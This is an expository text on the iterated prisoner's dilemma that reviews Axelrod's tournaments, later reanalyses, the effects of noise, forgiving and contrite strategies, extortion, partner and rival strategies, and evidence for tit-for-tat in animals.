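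In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) calls a strategy collectively stable if no newcomer can earn more against it than it earns against itself. This is weaker than Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability because it allows ties. Since unconditional cooperators tie with tit-for-tat players, tit-for-tat can be collectively stable but not evolutionarily stable.

Axelrod also proved that a strategy that is never the first to defect can be collectively stable only if it might retaliate against the other player's first defection. Otherwise a newcomer could make that defection and lose nothing. Always defecting is collectively stable whatever the value of w.

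When w falls, reciprocity can break down between people who have cooperated for years. Axelrod gives the example of a manufacturer close to bankruptcy. Even its best customers start refusing to pay because they no longer expect to need it again. They claim that the goods were faulty or late.

### How a few reciprocators get started

If permanent defection is always stable, it is unclear how cooperation could begin. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors does slightly worse than they do. When w is 0.9, two defectors who meet can expect to earn 10 points each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector can expect only 9, because it gets nothing in the first round and 1 point in each later round.

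But two tit-for-tat players who meet earn 30 each. Suppose a small group of them arrives, and each member has a share p of its interactions with the others in the group. The defectors hardly ever meet the newcomers, so they still average about 10. The newcomers average 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 if p is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

With these payoffs the threshold for p is (1 − w)/(3 − w). It rises to 20 per cent when w is one half, and falls to about one interaction in 580 when w is 0.99654, the value in Axelrod's second tournament. (Axelrod says that one in a thousand is enough, but by his own formula that is too few.)

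This argument holds only if the newcomers meet each other more often than they would by chance. Axelrod imagines a business school teacher whose students all reciprocate in the firms they join. They lose money by reciprocating if they scatter across the whole economy, but make money if one in twenty of their dealings is with a classmate. The algebra doesn't explain why reciprocators would cluster, although an obvious possibility is that they are relatives who live near each other. Once tit-for-tat players make up about 6 per cent of the population, they no longer need to cluster. Even if everyone meets at random, their average of 21p + 9 is higher than the defectors' 4p + 10, where p is now the tit-for-tat players' share of the population.

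Defectors, by contrast, can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players by arriving in a cluster. The tit-for-tat players earn 30 each, while a defector earns 14 against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against another defector, so no mixture of opponents can raise its average to 30. Axelrod proved that any strategy that never defects first can resist a cluster of newcomers if it can resist a single one.

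### The first tournament

These results show what happens when nearly everyone plays the same strategy, not how to treat an unfamiliar partner. No strategy is best against all partners. The best reply to someone who always defects is to always defect, while the best reply to someone who plays grim is never to defect, provided w is high enough. A good strategy therefore does well against whatever other strategies are around.

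Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received 14 entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose its moves at random. Axelrod ran the tournament five times and ranked the programs by their average points per game. In a 200-round game, two programs that always cooperate with each other score 600 points each, and two that always defect score 200 each.

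Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, which won with an average score of 504. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's term for a strategy that is never the first to defect (he ignored defections in the last couple of rounds). They averaged between 472 and 504, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 with one another, and because eight of the 15 programs were nice, each could expect this score in more than half of its games. Niceness would have helped much less in a field with only one or two nice programs.

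Tit-for-tat won even though it can never outscore an opponent. The two scores move apart only in rounds where one player defects and the other cooperates. Tit-for-tat loses 5 points to its opponent when the opponent switches from cooperating to defecting, and gets them back when the opponent switches to cooperating again. The switch to defecting has to come first, so tit-for-tat is always either level or exactly 5 points behind.

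A game against an entry called Joss shows that such a lead can be of little value. Joss played like tit-for-tat, except that it defected after 10 per cent of its partner's cooperative moves. The two programs cooperated for five rounds, and then Joss defected. Tit-for-tat retaliated, Joss retaliated against the retaliation, and for 19 rounds they took turns defecting. Joss made another unprovoked defection in the 25th round, and from then on both programs defected in every round. Joss finished with 241 points and tit-for-tat with 236, when they could have had 600 each.

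Axelrod thought that many entrants had considered that a defection might provoke retaliation, but had missed that their own program would then retaliate in turn, so a single defection could echo back and forth for the rest of the game.

The ranking of the nice programs depended mostly on how they scored against two of the other programs. One of these, Downing, estimated how likely its partner was to cooperate after it cooperated and after it defected. It initially assumed that its moves made no difference, so it defected in the first two rounds, which started most of its games badly. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who submitted tit-for-tat.) Against Downing, tit-for-tat earned 597 points and the second-placed program, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, earned 601. The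 other six nice programs earned between 158 and 309. If tit-for-tat had earned only their average of 223, it would have finished fifth instead of first.

Axelrod found three programs that would have beaten tit-for-tat if anyone had entered them. One was Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after its partner defects twice in a row. He had sent it to all the entrants as a sample program. Another was a version of Downing that began with more optimistic assumptions. He concluded that even experts were too competitive, too unforgiving and too pessimistic about how their partners would respond.

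### The second tournament

Axelrod sent these findings to the entrants in a second, larger tournament. He received 62 programs from six countries, and the random program brought the total to 63. The entrants ranged from professors to a ten-year-old computer hobbyist. This time the entrants did not know when a game would end, because each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. Axelrod drew five game lengths from this distribution in advance and used them for every pair.

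Tit-for-tat won again, although the entrants knew it had won before and could have tried to improve on it. Of the 62 entries, 39 were nice, including 14 of the top 15 but only one of the bottom 15.

Tit for Two Tats would have won the first tournament, but it came only 24th when John Maynard Smith entered it in the second. Some entrants had concluded from the first tournament that forgiving strategies do well, while others had decided to exploit them. A program called Tester defected in the first round to check whether its partner would retaliate. If the partner ever did, Tester cooperated once as an apology and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it soon began to defect in every other round. Tit for Two Tats retaliates only after two defections in a row, so it never retaliated against Tester. Once this pattern began, it averaged 1.5 points a round while Tester averaged 4. But Tester did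 badly against less tolerant programs and came 46th.

Axelrod then tested how far the result depended on which programs had entered. He reweighted the field in six ways, each giving more influence to a different kind of opponent. Tit-for-tat won five of these tournaments and came second in the other. He also simulated a series of future tournaments in which each program's share of the field grew or shrank with its score. Tit-for-tat led throughout and was still growing fastest after 1,000 generations. Harrington, the only program among the top 15 that was not nice, did well for about 200 generations by exploiting weak opponents, but died out after they did.

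Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four properties:

- It is nice, so it doesn't start unnecessary conflicts.
- It is retaliatory, so its partner has no reason to keep defecting.
- It is forgiving, since it cooperates again as soon as its partner does.
- It is clear, so its partner can work out that cooperating is the best response.

The evidence is strongest for niceness, which separated high scores from low ones in both tournaments. Tester's success against Tit for Two Tats shows the value of retaliating promptly. The evidence for clarity is weaker. Axelrod inferred its value from a single winner, and clarity helps only against partners that can adapt to what they observe. Short programs, which one might expect to be clearer, did no better on average than long ones.

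### How much depends on the field

Which program wins can depend on the other entrants. Suppose ten programs play 200 rounds against each other and against copies of themselves. Five play tit-for-tat, four always cooperate and one always defects. Tit-for-tat wins with an average of 560 points per match, and the defector averages 522. If one entrant switches from tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat still averages 560, but the defector can exploit one more program and wins with 602.

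A tournament can therefore show that a strategy does well against a particular set of opponents, but not that it would do well against strategies nobody entered. It can also expose mistakes, such as Joss's, that a designer might not foresee. In Axelrod's second tournament, the entrants also knew that they would probably face tit-for-tat and similar strategies, so many of them designed programs that would score well when paired with it.

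Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, tested how reliable the original result was. The code for the first tournament no longer exists, but the entries in the second survive in Fortran, an old programming language. Knight and colleagues got this code running on modern computers and repeated the tournament 25,000 times.

Repetition matters because some programs make random choices, so the scores vary from run to run. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in the original tournament, won about 31 per cent. It plays much like tit-for-tat but can escape from mutual or alternating defection, and every 25 rounds it checks whether its partner seems random or mostly uncooperative. Tit-for-tat was therefore the most likely winner, but Borufsen's program could easily have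 won and become famous instead.

The original runner-up, by Danny Champion, fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues found and corrected a bug in its surviving code that could carry a count over from one match to the next. It isn't clear whether the bug affected the original result.

Knight and colleagues also found that programs cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average, and that the best ones cooperated almost perfectly with each other. These conditions suit a strategy that earns its points by cooperating with cooperators.

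Rerunning the tournament with the same programs shows how much the result depended on chance in their moves, but not how much it depended on who happened to enter. Knight and colleagues added up to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies, in every possible combination. Tit-for-tat won about 85 per cent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 per cent with two, 61 per cent with three and 75 per cent with four. A few extra entrants would probably not have changed the result. But with only four newcomers among 67 programs, the field still mostly suits tit-for-tat.

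When Knight and colleagues added all the strategies from a 2012 tournament to the original entries, tit-for-tat came fourth, behind Borufsen's program and two strategies that forgive more readily. When they introduced noise, giving each move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, average cooperation among the original entries fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit-for-tat finished below it. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is a little unfair, because the entrants might have written more tolerant programs if the rules had included noise.

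In their largest tournaments, all 272 strategies competed. Without noise, computer-trained programs took most of the top places, and Borufsen's came 16th, the best of the original entries. With noise, the best original entry placed higher, coming fifth when 1 per cent of moves went wrong and third when 5 per cent did. Some of the more complicated programs from 1980 may have been suited to problems that rarely came up in Axelrod's tournament.

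### Changing the format, the scoring and the payoffs

Rapoport, Seale and Colman used the original scores from the first tournament to test a different format with the same 15 programs. They divided the programs into three groups of five and sent the winner of each group to a final, repeating this for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 per cent of cases, but it won only 11 per cent of these two-stage tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30 per cent, and another nice program, listed in the table as S&R, won 25 per cent.

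The margins were often tiny, so this is less damaging to tit-for-tat than it seems. Both of the more successful programs scored 600 against tit-for-tat, which scored 595. Those scores result if both sides cooperate for 198 rounds and the other program then defects in the last two. If Tideman and Chieruzzi's program played tit-for-tat, a third program that never defects first, and itself, it would total 1,796 points and each of the others 1,795. Defecting at the end of a game whose length everyone knew therefore often decided finals between nice programs. That advantage disappears if players can't tell which round is the last, as in the second tournament.

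The analysis is more convincing about the source of tit-for-tat's original lead. When Rapoport and colleagues had only the eight nice programs play each other, tit-for-tat was one of four that tied for last. It had won the full tournament because of how it handled programs like Downing, which rarely reach a final.

They also ranked the programs by wins, meaning the number of opponents each program outscored. Tit-for-tat came last, with no wins. The program with the most wins, 12, was 11th on points. Across the whole field, the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.10. In a 2004 tournament with noise and 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points.

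If programs were judged by wins instead of points, however, nobody would have a reason to cooperate and there would be no dilemma, because a program that always defects can never finish behind its opponent. Points are the better measure for a firm that wants profits or an animal that needs food. Two rivals for the same job might care more about who comes out ahead, and tit-for-tat is a poor strategy for them. Rapoport and colleagues are right that Axelrod never said exactly what he meant by an "effective" strategy.

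Their remaining objection is that Axelrod used only one set of payoffs. They mention another, with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50, which produced the least cooperation of the seven versions that Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah tested on people. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit-for-tat would not win a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, though they did not run one. It might struggle because the stability conditions would be harder to meet. With payoffs of 50, 1, −1 and −50, both thresholds for w are already 49/51, or about 0.96, so a pair would need to expect at least 25 rounds together instead of three. One unprovoked defection would also wipe out a cooperator's earnings from 50 rounds of mutual cooperation.

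### Thousands of different tournaments

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 45,600 tournaments so that their results would not depend on a single set of competitors. They repeatedly drew a random set of strategies, ranging in size from 3 to the full 195. Each set played four tournaments, with and without noise and with either a fixed number of rounds or a random ending. The main results for tournaments with noise or random endings include only those in which the chance of an error, or of the game ending after any round, was at most 10 per cent.

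Each of the four tournament types had a different top strategy by typical rank, and tit-for-tat was not among the top 15 in any of them. Strategies that do well in one type often do much worse in another. DBS, a program designed for noisy games, came first in at least half of the noisy tournaments it entered, but it ranked 13th in the standard type and outside the top 15 in both types with random endings.

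Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that no single strategy does well everywhere, but one strategy in their table came close. A computer had trained it for noisy games, and it ranked among the top four in all four types of tournament. But it had an advantage because it had trained against strategies from the same library that supplied its tournament opponents. Its results don't show how it would do against strategies written by someone who had studied it.

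Glynatsi and colleagues then looked for what the successful strategies had in common and revised Axelrod's advice to players.

| Axelrod | Glynatsi and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Don't be envious of your partner's score | Be a little envious |
| Don't be the first to defect | Follow this rule if there is no noise or the game is long |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliate readily in short games and be generous in noisy ones |
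| Don't be too clever | Cleverness is acceptable |
| | Adjust to how cooperative the others are |

The disagreement about envy and cleverness comes largely from the trained strategies. Earlier research found that these strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. Axelrod's entrants had tried this too, but they often misjudged their opponents and provoked retaliation. His advice not to be too clever may therefore reflect the limits of what programmers could do in 1980 rather than a permanent feature of the game.

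The advice to adjust to the others rests on the finding that winners typically cooperated about as often as the average strategy in their tournament, except when games had both noise and a random ending. This correlation doesn't show that a strategy would do better by aiming for the average. Tit-for-tat didn't fit the pattern when it won. In Knight and colleagues' reruns of Axelrod's second tournament, it cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds, well above the average of 75 per cent. Tit-for-tat always cooperates about as often as its partner does, so its high rate means other programs cooperated more with it than with each other.

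## How errors, exploiters and changing populations undermine tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments, where every move came out as intended. When Knight and colleagues reversed 1 per cent of the moves, it finished outside the top ten. People and animals also make mistakes, and a player using tit-for-tat copies its opponent's mistakes.

### One mistake between two tit-for-tat players

Suppose Alice and Bob both play tit-for-tat with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In the second round Alice means to cooperate but defects by accident.

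| Round | Alice | Bob | Alice's points | Bob's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperates | Cooperates | 3 | 3 |
| **2** | Defects by mistake | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| **3** | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |
| **4** | Defects | Cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| **5** | Cooperates | Defects | 0 | 5 |

In round 3 Bob copies Alice's defection while Alice copies Bob's cooperation, and from then on they take turns defecting. Each averages 2.5 points a round until someone makes another mistake. If the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, mutual cooperation returns. If the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident, both keep defecting until a third mistake restarts the alternation.

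Over a very long game, the pair spends half its time alternating, because every spell of mutual cooperation or mutual defection ends in alternation. It spends a quarter of its time in mutual cooperation and a quarter in mutual defection. The average payoff is therefore 0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 2.25. Two players who toss a coin before every move earn the same average.

Rarer mistakes only delay this result. If each move has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, Alice and Bob can expect their first mistake after about 50 rounds. Their expected payoff falls from 2.90 in round 10 to 2.69 in round 34 and 2.38 in round 100. Two players who always try to cooperate average 2.99 with the same error rate, since neither reacts to the other's mistakes. Such noise matters little to tit-for-tat players who meet a few times, but in long relationships they lose more than a third of what they would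 gain by both cooperating rather than both defecting.

### Forgiveness, contrition and win-stay lose-shift

Generous tit-for-tat answers a fixed share of defections with cooperation. If Bob and Alice each forgive one defection in three, Bob may end the alternation immediately, and if he doesn't, Alice may end it in the next round. On average, two retaliations follow each mistake.

Too much forgiveness would tempt Alice to defect deliberately. Defecting once gains her 2 points, but if Bob retaliates in the next round while she cooperates, she loses 3. If Bob forgives with probability g and the game almost certainly continues, her expected loss is 3(1 − g), which is at least as large as her gain only if g is no more than 1/3. Permanent defection would earn her 5g + (1 − g) points a round, which exceeds the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation only if g is above 1/2, so the limit on forgiveness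 is 1/3. The limit is lower in shorter games, at about 0.26 when the continuation probability w is 0.9.

In the donation game, the limit on forgiveness for long games is 1 − c/b, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player, so players can forgive more when c is small relative to b. *Incipient Cognition Solves the Spatial Reciprocity Conundrum of Cooperation* reports the same pattern in simulations where players interact with their neighbours in a network. Players evolved to forgive defections often when the temptation to defect was low.

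Contrite tit-for-tat applies Sugden's idea of standing to a pair of players. A player who defects without good reason loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. A player retaliates only if she is in good standing and her partner is not. After her mistake, Alice cooperates in round 3 while Bob retaliates. His defection was justified, so she doesn't retaliate in turn, and both cooperate from round 4.

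This works only if both players know that Alice defected. Suppose she cooperates in round 2 but Bob wrongly sees a defection. He retaliates in round 3, which Alice considers unjustified because she cooperated. She retaliates in round 4, Bob considers that unjustified too, and they keep taking turns defecting, as two ordinary tit-for-tat players would.

Win-stay lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. In round 2 Alice earns 5 and Bob earns 0, so in round 3 she defects again and he switches to defection. Both earn 1, so both switch to cooperation in round 4.

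The table shows what happens after Alice's mistake under each strategy. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, and Alice's move comes first. The run for generous tit-for-tat is a typical one, with two retaliations. The last column gives the long-run average payoff if 1 per cent of moves go wrong.

| Both play | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | DC | CD | DC | CD | 2.25 |
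| **Generous tit-for-tat (1/3)** | DC | CD | DC | CC | 2.97 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | DC | CD | CC | CC | 2.98 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | DC | DD | CC | CC | 2.95 |

Generosity, contrition and win-stay lose-shift each recover nearly everything that tit-for-tat loses to errors when it plays itself, so the choice between them depends on how they do against other strategies. When Jianzhong Wu and Axelrod compared them in 1995, generosity did well against players that had not adapted to noise, and contrition did even better against players that had. Win-stay lose-shift was not robust. It cooperates every other round against a player that always defects, so it averages 0.5 points a round while the defector averages 3.

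Win-stay lose-shift has an advantage over the other two because it exploits unconditional cooperators. If it defects by accident against one, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. This stops unconditional cooperators from spreading, which makes it harder for defectors to return. In simulations that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1993, players could respond to both players' last moves, and most populations ended up with win-stay lose-shift or a similar strategy.

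With the usual payoffs, however, win-stay lose-shift is slightly too forgiving. A partner who deliberately defects once earns 5 points and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation. Because the game may end before the second round, defecting earns more on average. A version that sometimes keeps defecting after mutual defection removes this incentive. If T is 4 instead of 5, the original strategy is stable as long as w is at least one half.

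Sasidevan and Sinha (2016), in *Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies*, give a reason why selfish players might choose this strategy. After mutual cooperation or mutual defection, the players are in identical positions. If each assumes the other will reason the same way and make the same choice, each prefers to cooperate. After one has cooperated and the other defected, their positions differ and this reasoning no longer applies. However, a player who thinks her partner's choice is independent of her own would still rather defect, even when their positions are identical.

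### Why no strategy is secure

Other strategies can displace tit-for-tat in a population even when players make no mistakes. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if future rounds matter enough.

They showed how two rare newcomers can together displace tit-for-tat. One, Tit for Two Tats, retaliates only after two defections in a row. It and tit-for-tat always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same when they meet. The other, suspicious tit-for-tat, defects in the first round and then copies its partner. When w is 0.9, tit-for-tat earns 23.7 points on average against the suspicious player, because the two take turns defecting. Tit for Two Tats earns 27, because it ignores the opening defection and the suspicious player then copies its cooperation. As long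 as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, Tit for Two Tats does better than tit-for-tat and can spread.

When a pure strategy plays against itself, the sequence of moves is always the same. Selection therefore cannot act on how the strategy would respond to any other sequence, and newcomers that differ only in those responses earn just as much. Permanent defection is vulnerable for the same reason. Suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies its partner's previous move, never cooperates in a population of defectors, so it can become common by chance. A player who cooperates first can then do well.

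Mistakes partly remove this weakness, because they expose to selection responses that would otherwise never occur. Boyd showed in 1989 that contrite tit-for-tat can be evolutionarily stable if players sometimes defect by accident. But when mistakes are rare, selection on these responses is weak, and they can still change by chance.

Unconditional cooperators can drift into a population of tit-for-tat players in the same way, since everyone cooperates and earns 30 points when w is 0.9. A defector earns 14 against tit-for-tat but 50 against an unconditional cooperator. Once unconditional cooperators make up more than 44 per cent of the population, a rare defector averages more than 30, so defection spreads.

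With noise, selection favours unconditional cooperators over tit-for-tat players. If 1 per cent of moves go wrong, an unconditional cooperator averages 2.96 points a round in a long game with a tit-for-tat player, while two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 with each other. Unconditional cooperators restore cooperation after a mistake, but defectors can exploit them, so their spread makes it easier for defectors to return.

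Nowak and Sigmund had observed the first part of such a cycle in simulations in 1992. They started with many strategies that cooperated with some probability depending on the partner's last move, plus one close to tit-for-tat. Permanent defectors spread first by exploiting the others. When few victims remained, the tit-for-tat players spread because they cooperated with one another. They then gave way to generous tit-for-tat, which forgave about one defection in three. If still more forgiving players then spread through selection or chance, the population approaches unconditional cooperation, and defectors can exploit it again.

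A population that cycles between strategies can still cooperate most of the time. In 2005, Lorens Imhof, Drew Fudenberg and Nowak studied permanent defection, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation in finite populations. Permanent defection was the only strategy that was a strict best reply to itself, yet when mutations were rare, the population could spend almost all its time playing tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat can therefore be common even though it can't resist every newcomer.

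How long each phase lasts depends on factors that have little to do with the payoffs. In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) let strategies evolve as probabilities encoded in genes. Whether populations ended up cooperating or defecting depended on how often genes mutated, how quickly new players replaced old ones and how much players remembered. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that intermediate mutation rates can produce high levels of cooperation, partly because a diverse population of cooperators is harder to exploit than a uniform one.

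Modellers give reciprocity an advantage when they include only unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and permanent defection. There are eight pure strategies that remember only the partner's last move, each defined by its first move and its replies to cooperation and defection. Suspicious tit-for-tat is one of them. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends using an unbiased set of strategies of equal complexity. If the set is unlimited, no strategy can win permanently, according to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, because every equilibrium can be displaced by some sequence of newcomers.

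Payoffs can also change. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin had found that generous strategies persist in evolving populations, but *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014) describes a gloomier result from their later model, in which players could also evolve to make larger contributions. Larger contributions increased the benefits of mutual cooperation but could also increase the temptation to defect, until cooperation collapsed.

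### One equilibrium among many

Tit-for-tat is one of many strategies that can support cooperation between selfish players, as game theorists knew long before Axelrod's tournaments. John Nash commented on a draft of Flood and Dresher's report on the first prisoner's dilemma experiment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noted that grim, which always defects once the other player has defected, is an equilibrium strategy if the game has no fixed end.

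Each player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can guarantee an average of at least 1 point a round by always defecting. The folk theorem is the general result that any achievable pair of averages, both above 1, can be an equilibrium outcome if w is close enough to 1.

These outcomes need not be fair. Suppose Alice always cooperates, while Bob defects every third round. Alice averages 2 points a round and Bob averages 3.67. If either departs from this pattern, the other defects permanently. When w is 0.9, neither gains by departing, since even Alice prefers an average of 2 to permanent defection. A similar threat could keep two players cooperating only one round in ten.

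The economist Ken Binmore therefore argued that Axelrod had overstated the importance of tit-for-tat. If many arrangements are stable, the difficult question is how people settle on one of them, and the stability of tit-for-tat doesn't answer it. Axelrod's tournaments provide evidence on this question only for the programs that happened to enter.

Tit-for-tat also relies on a threat that a selfish player would rather not carry out. Suppose Alice has just defected and will play tit-for-tat from now on. If Bob retaliates, they take turns defecting, and he can expect 26.3 points when w is 0.9. If he ignores the defection, they return to cooperation and he can expect 30. Forgiving is better for Bob whenever w exceeds two thirds, the same threshold above which tit-for-tat deters defection. Alice therefore has reason to doubt that Bob will retaliate, unless he does so out of habit or anger.

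### Extortion

In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson showed that one player can impose a fixed relationship between the two players' scores, whatever the other does. They called strategies that do this "zero-determinant" because they set a mathematical quantity called a determinant to zero. Tit-for-tat is an example, since in a long game it makes the players' average scores equal.

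An extortioner instead makes sure that its own gain is a multiple of its partner's, where each player's gain is the amount by which the average exceeds 1, the payoff for mutual defection. Press and Dyson give a strategy for which the multiple is three. The extortioner cooperates with these probabilities:

| In the last round | Probability of cooperating now |
|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 11/13 |
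| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | 1/2 |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 |

If the partner always cooperates, the extortioner settles into cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11 on average. The partner therefore earns 3 × 7/11, or 1.91, and the extortioner earns (3 × 7 + 5 × 4)/11, or 3.73. Their gains over mutual defection are 0.91 and 2.73, a ratio of three. The ratio stays the same if the partner cooperates less:

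| The partner cooperates | Partner's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **In half the rounds, at random** | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| **Always** | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A partner who experiments and keeps whatever earns more will end up always cooperating, although the extortioner gets most of the benefit. The partner can reduce the extortioner's earnings only by accepting less too, as in the ultimatum game. In an experiment published in 2014, many human volunteers withheld cooperation from extortionate programs, and those programs earned less than generous ones.

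Extortion does badly in evolving populations because extortioners meet each other. Each tries to gain three times as much as the other above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, which is possible only if neither gains anything, so both average 1. Unconditional cooperators average 1.91 against these extortioners, so they can invade a population of them. Tit-for-tat players hold an extortioner to an average of 1 in long games while earning 3 with each other.

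Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze said their 2013 analysis demonstrated that "winning is not everything". The same year, Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund found that extortioners can help cooperation evolve, because they break up populations of defectors and then give way to cooperators. Extortion can last when two populations evolve separately, as hosts and parasites do, because extortioners in the same population never play each other. The population that adapts more slowly then has the advantage, because the other adjusts to its demands.

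### Partners and rivals

Hilbe, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Nowak used these results in 2018 to distinguish two kinds of strategy. A partner strategy never defects first, and it limits the other player's average payoff to at most the reward for mutual cooperation. The other player can average that full reward only if the partner does too. A rival strategy always earns at least as much as the other player. Generous tit-for-tat is a partner if it forgives no more than a third of defections, while extortion and permanent defection are rivals.

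In a long game without mistakes, tit-for-tat is both a partner, because it cooperates fully with its own kind, and a rival, because no opponent can get more than one defection ahead of it. With mistakes it is no longer a partner, because two tit-for-tat players earn an average of only 2.25 per round, less than they would from full cooperation.

Whether partner or rival strategies evolve depends partly on population size. Suppose a player can give up 1 point to make an opponent lose 2. In a population of two, the player gains 1 point relative to its only competitor. In a population of a thousand, it also loses 1 point relative to each of the other 998 players. Rival strategies therefore tend to do well in small populations and partner strategies in large ones, provided the benefit of cooperation is large enough.

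Players with longer memories can be partners and rivals at once, even when they make mistakes. *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity* (2023) reports that such "friendly rivals" played little part in simulations of a single mixed population. They became dominant when the population was divided into groups and players could remember three rounds. Efferson and colleagues likewise found that reciprocity was more secure when groups competed.

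Some computer-trained strategies protect themselves by recognising their own kind. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, a 2017 study by Knight, Harper and colleagues, tested pairs of strategies against each other in evolving populations. Some of the strategies that best resisted invasion had evolved a "handshake", a fixed sequence of opening moves. They cooperated with partners that made the same moves and defected against others.

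### Responding to who the opponent is

In *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), the physicists Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel go further and let players treat different opponents differently from the start. Their work began after Feigel noticed that the small populations of neural networks he was evolving, which are programs loosely modelled on the brain, kept becoming cooperative for no obvious reason.

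In the Nautilus interview *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?*, Morozov explained the model using payoffs of 10 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 20 and a lone cooperator loses 10. In the ordinary version, each player inherits one probability of cooperating and applies it to everyone. Defecting always earns 10 more than cooperating, and the simulated populations collapse into defection within about 500 generations.

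In the new version, a player's probability of cooperating depends on the opponent. A player might cooperate with its own group and with group three but defect against group two. Morozov and Feigel assume no family ties, no spatial arrangement and no explicit rule for returning favours, but players must be able to recognise opponents consistently over several encounters. Cooperation often evolves under these conditions, but not always. A figure accompanying the AlphaGalileo press release *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* shows two populations over 2,000 generations. One becomes almost completely cooperative and stays that way, while the other collapses into selfishness.

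What happens to a successful group depends on how its members treat each other. Suppose a new type defects against everyone else while they cooperate with it. It earns a payoff of 20 in each encounter, compared with 10 for the others, so it spreads quickly. Once it is common, its members mostly meet each other. If they cooperate, they earn 10, but if they don't, they earn nothing and the population collapses. Eventually a new mutant begins to outcompete even a cooperative group, and a chaotic period follows until another group takes over.

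Unlike tit-for-tat players, players in the model can respond to who the opponent is as well as to what the opponent last did, so one accidental defection need not start a series of retaliations. But deception and mistakes about identity matter more. A defector that looks like a member of a favoured group could exploit everyone who favours that group. Morozov leaves this possibility to future research.

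Some of the publicity is overstated. Rutgers University's *A Rutgers-led study offers a hopeful twist* quotes Morozov as saying that, according to the prisoner's dilemma, "cheaters always take over in the long run". That is true of the model in which each player treats everyone alike, but decades of work on reciprocity had already shown that conditional strategies can do better. The claim that cooperation needs no relatedness also needs qualifying. If players who look alike inherit the same habit of helping each other, help goes mainly to other helpers, which is relatedness in the broad sense that Hamilton adopted in 1975. The new result is that such discrimination can arise and sustain cooperation without the modeller building it in.

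### Tit-for-tat in animals

Biologists have found few convincing cases of animals playing tit-for-tat, though they expected to find many. Peter Hammerstein complained in 2003 that three decades of research on reciprocity had produced only a modest number of examples. To show that an animal plays tit-for-tat, researchers must establish that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, that the same individuals meet repeatedly, and that each one's help depends on what the other did before.

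The best-known experiment used sticklebacks, small fish that approach a predator to inspect it. In 1987 Manfred Milinski put a single stickleback in a tank with a mirror, so that its reflection acted as a companion. A mirror parallel to the tank made the reflection keep pace with the fish, while an angled mirror made it seem to fall behind. The fish went closer to the predator when the reflection kept pace, as tit-for-tat predicts.

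But a fish that prefers to stay near others would behave the same way. Milinski also inferred the payoffs rather than measuring them. If a stickleback learns enough about a predator to make inspection worthwhile even alone, it faces no prisoner's dilemma and does not need reciprocity.

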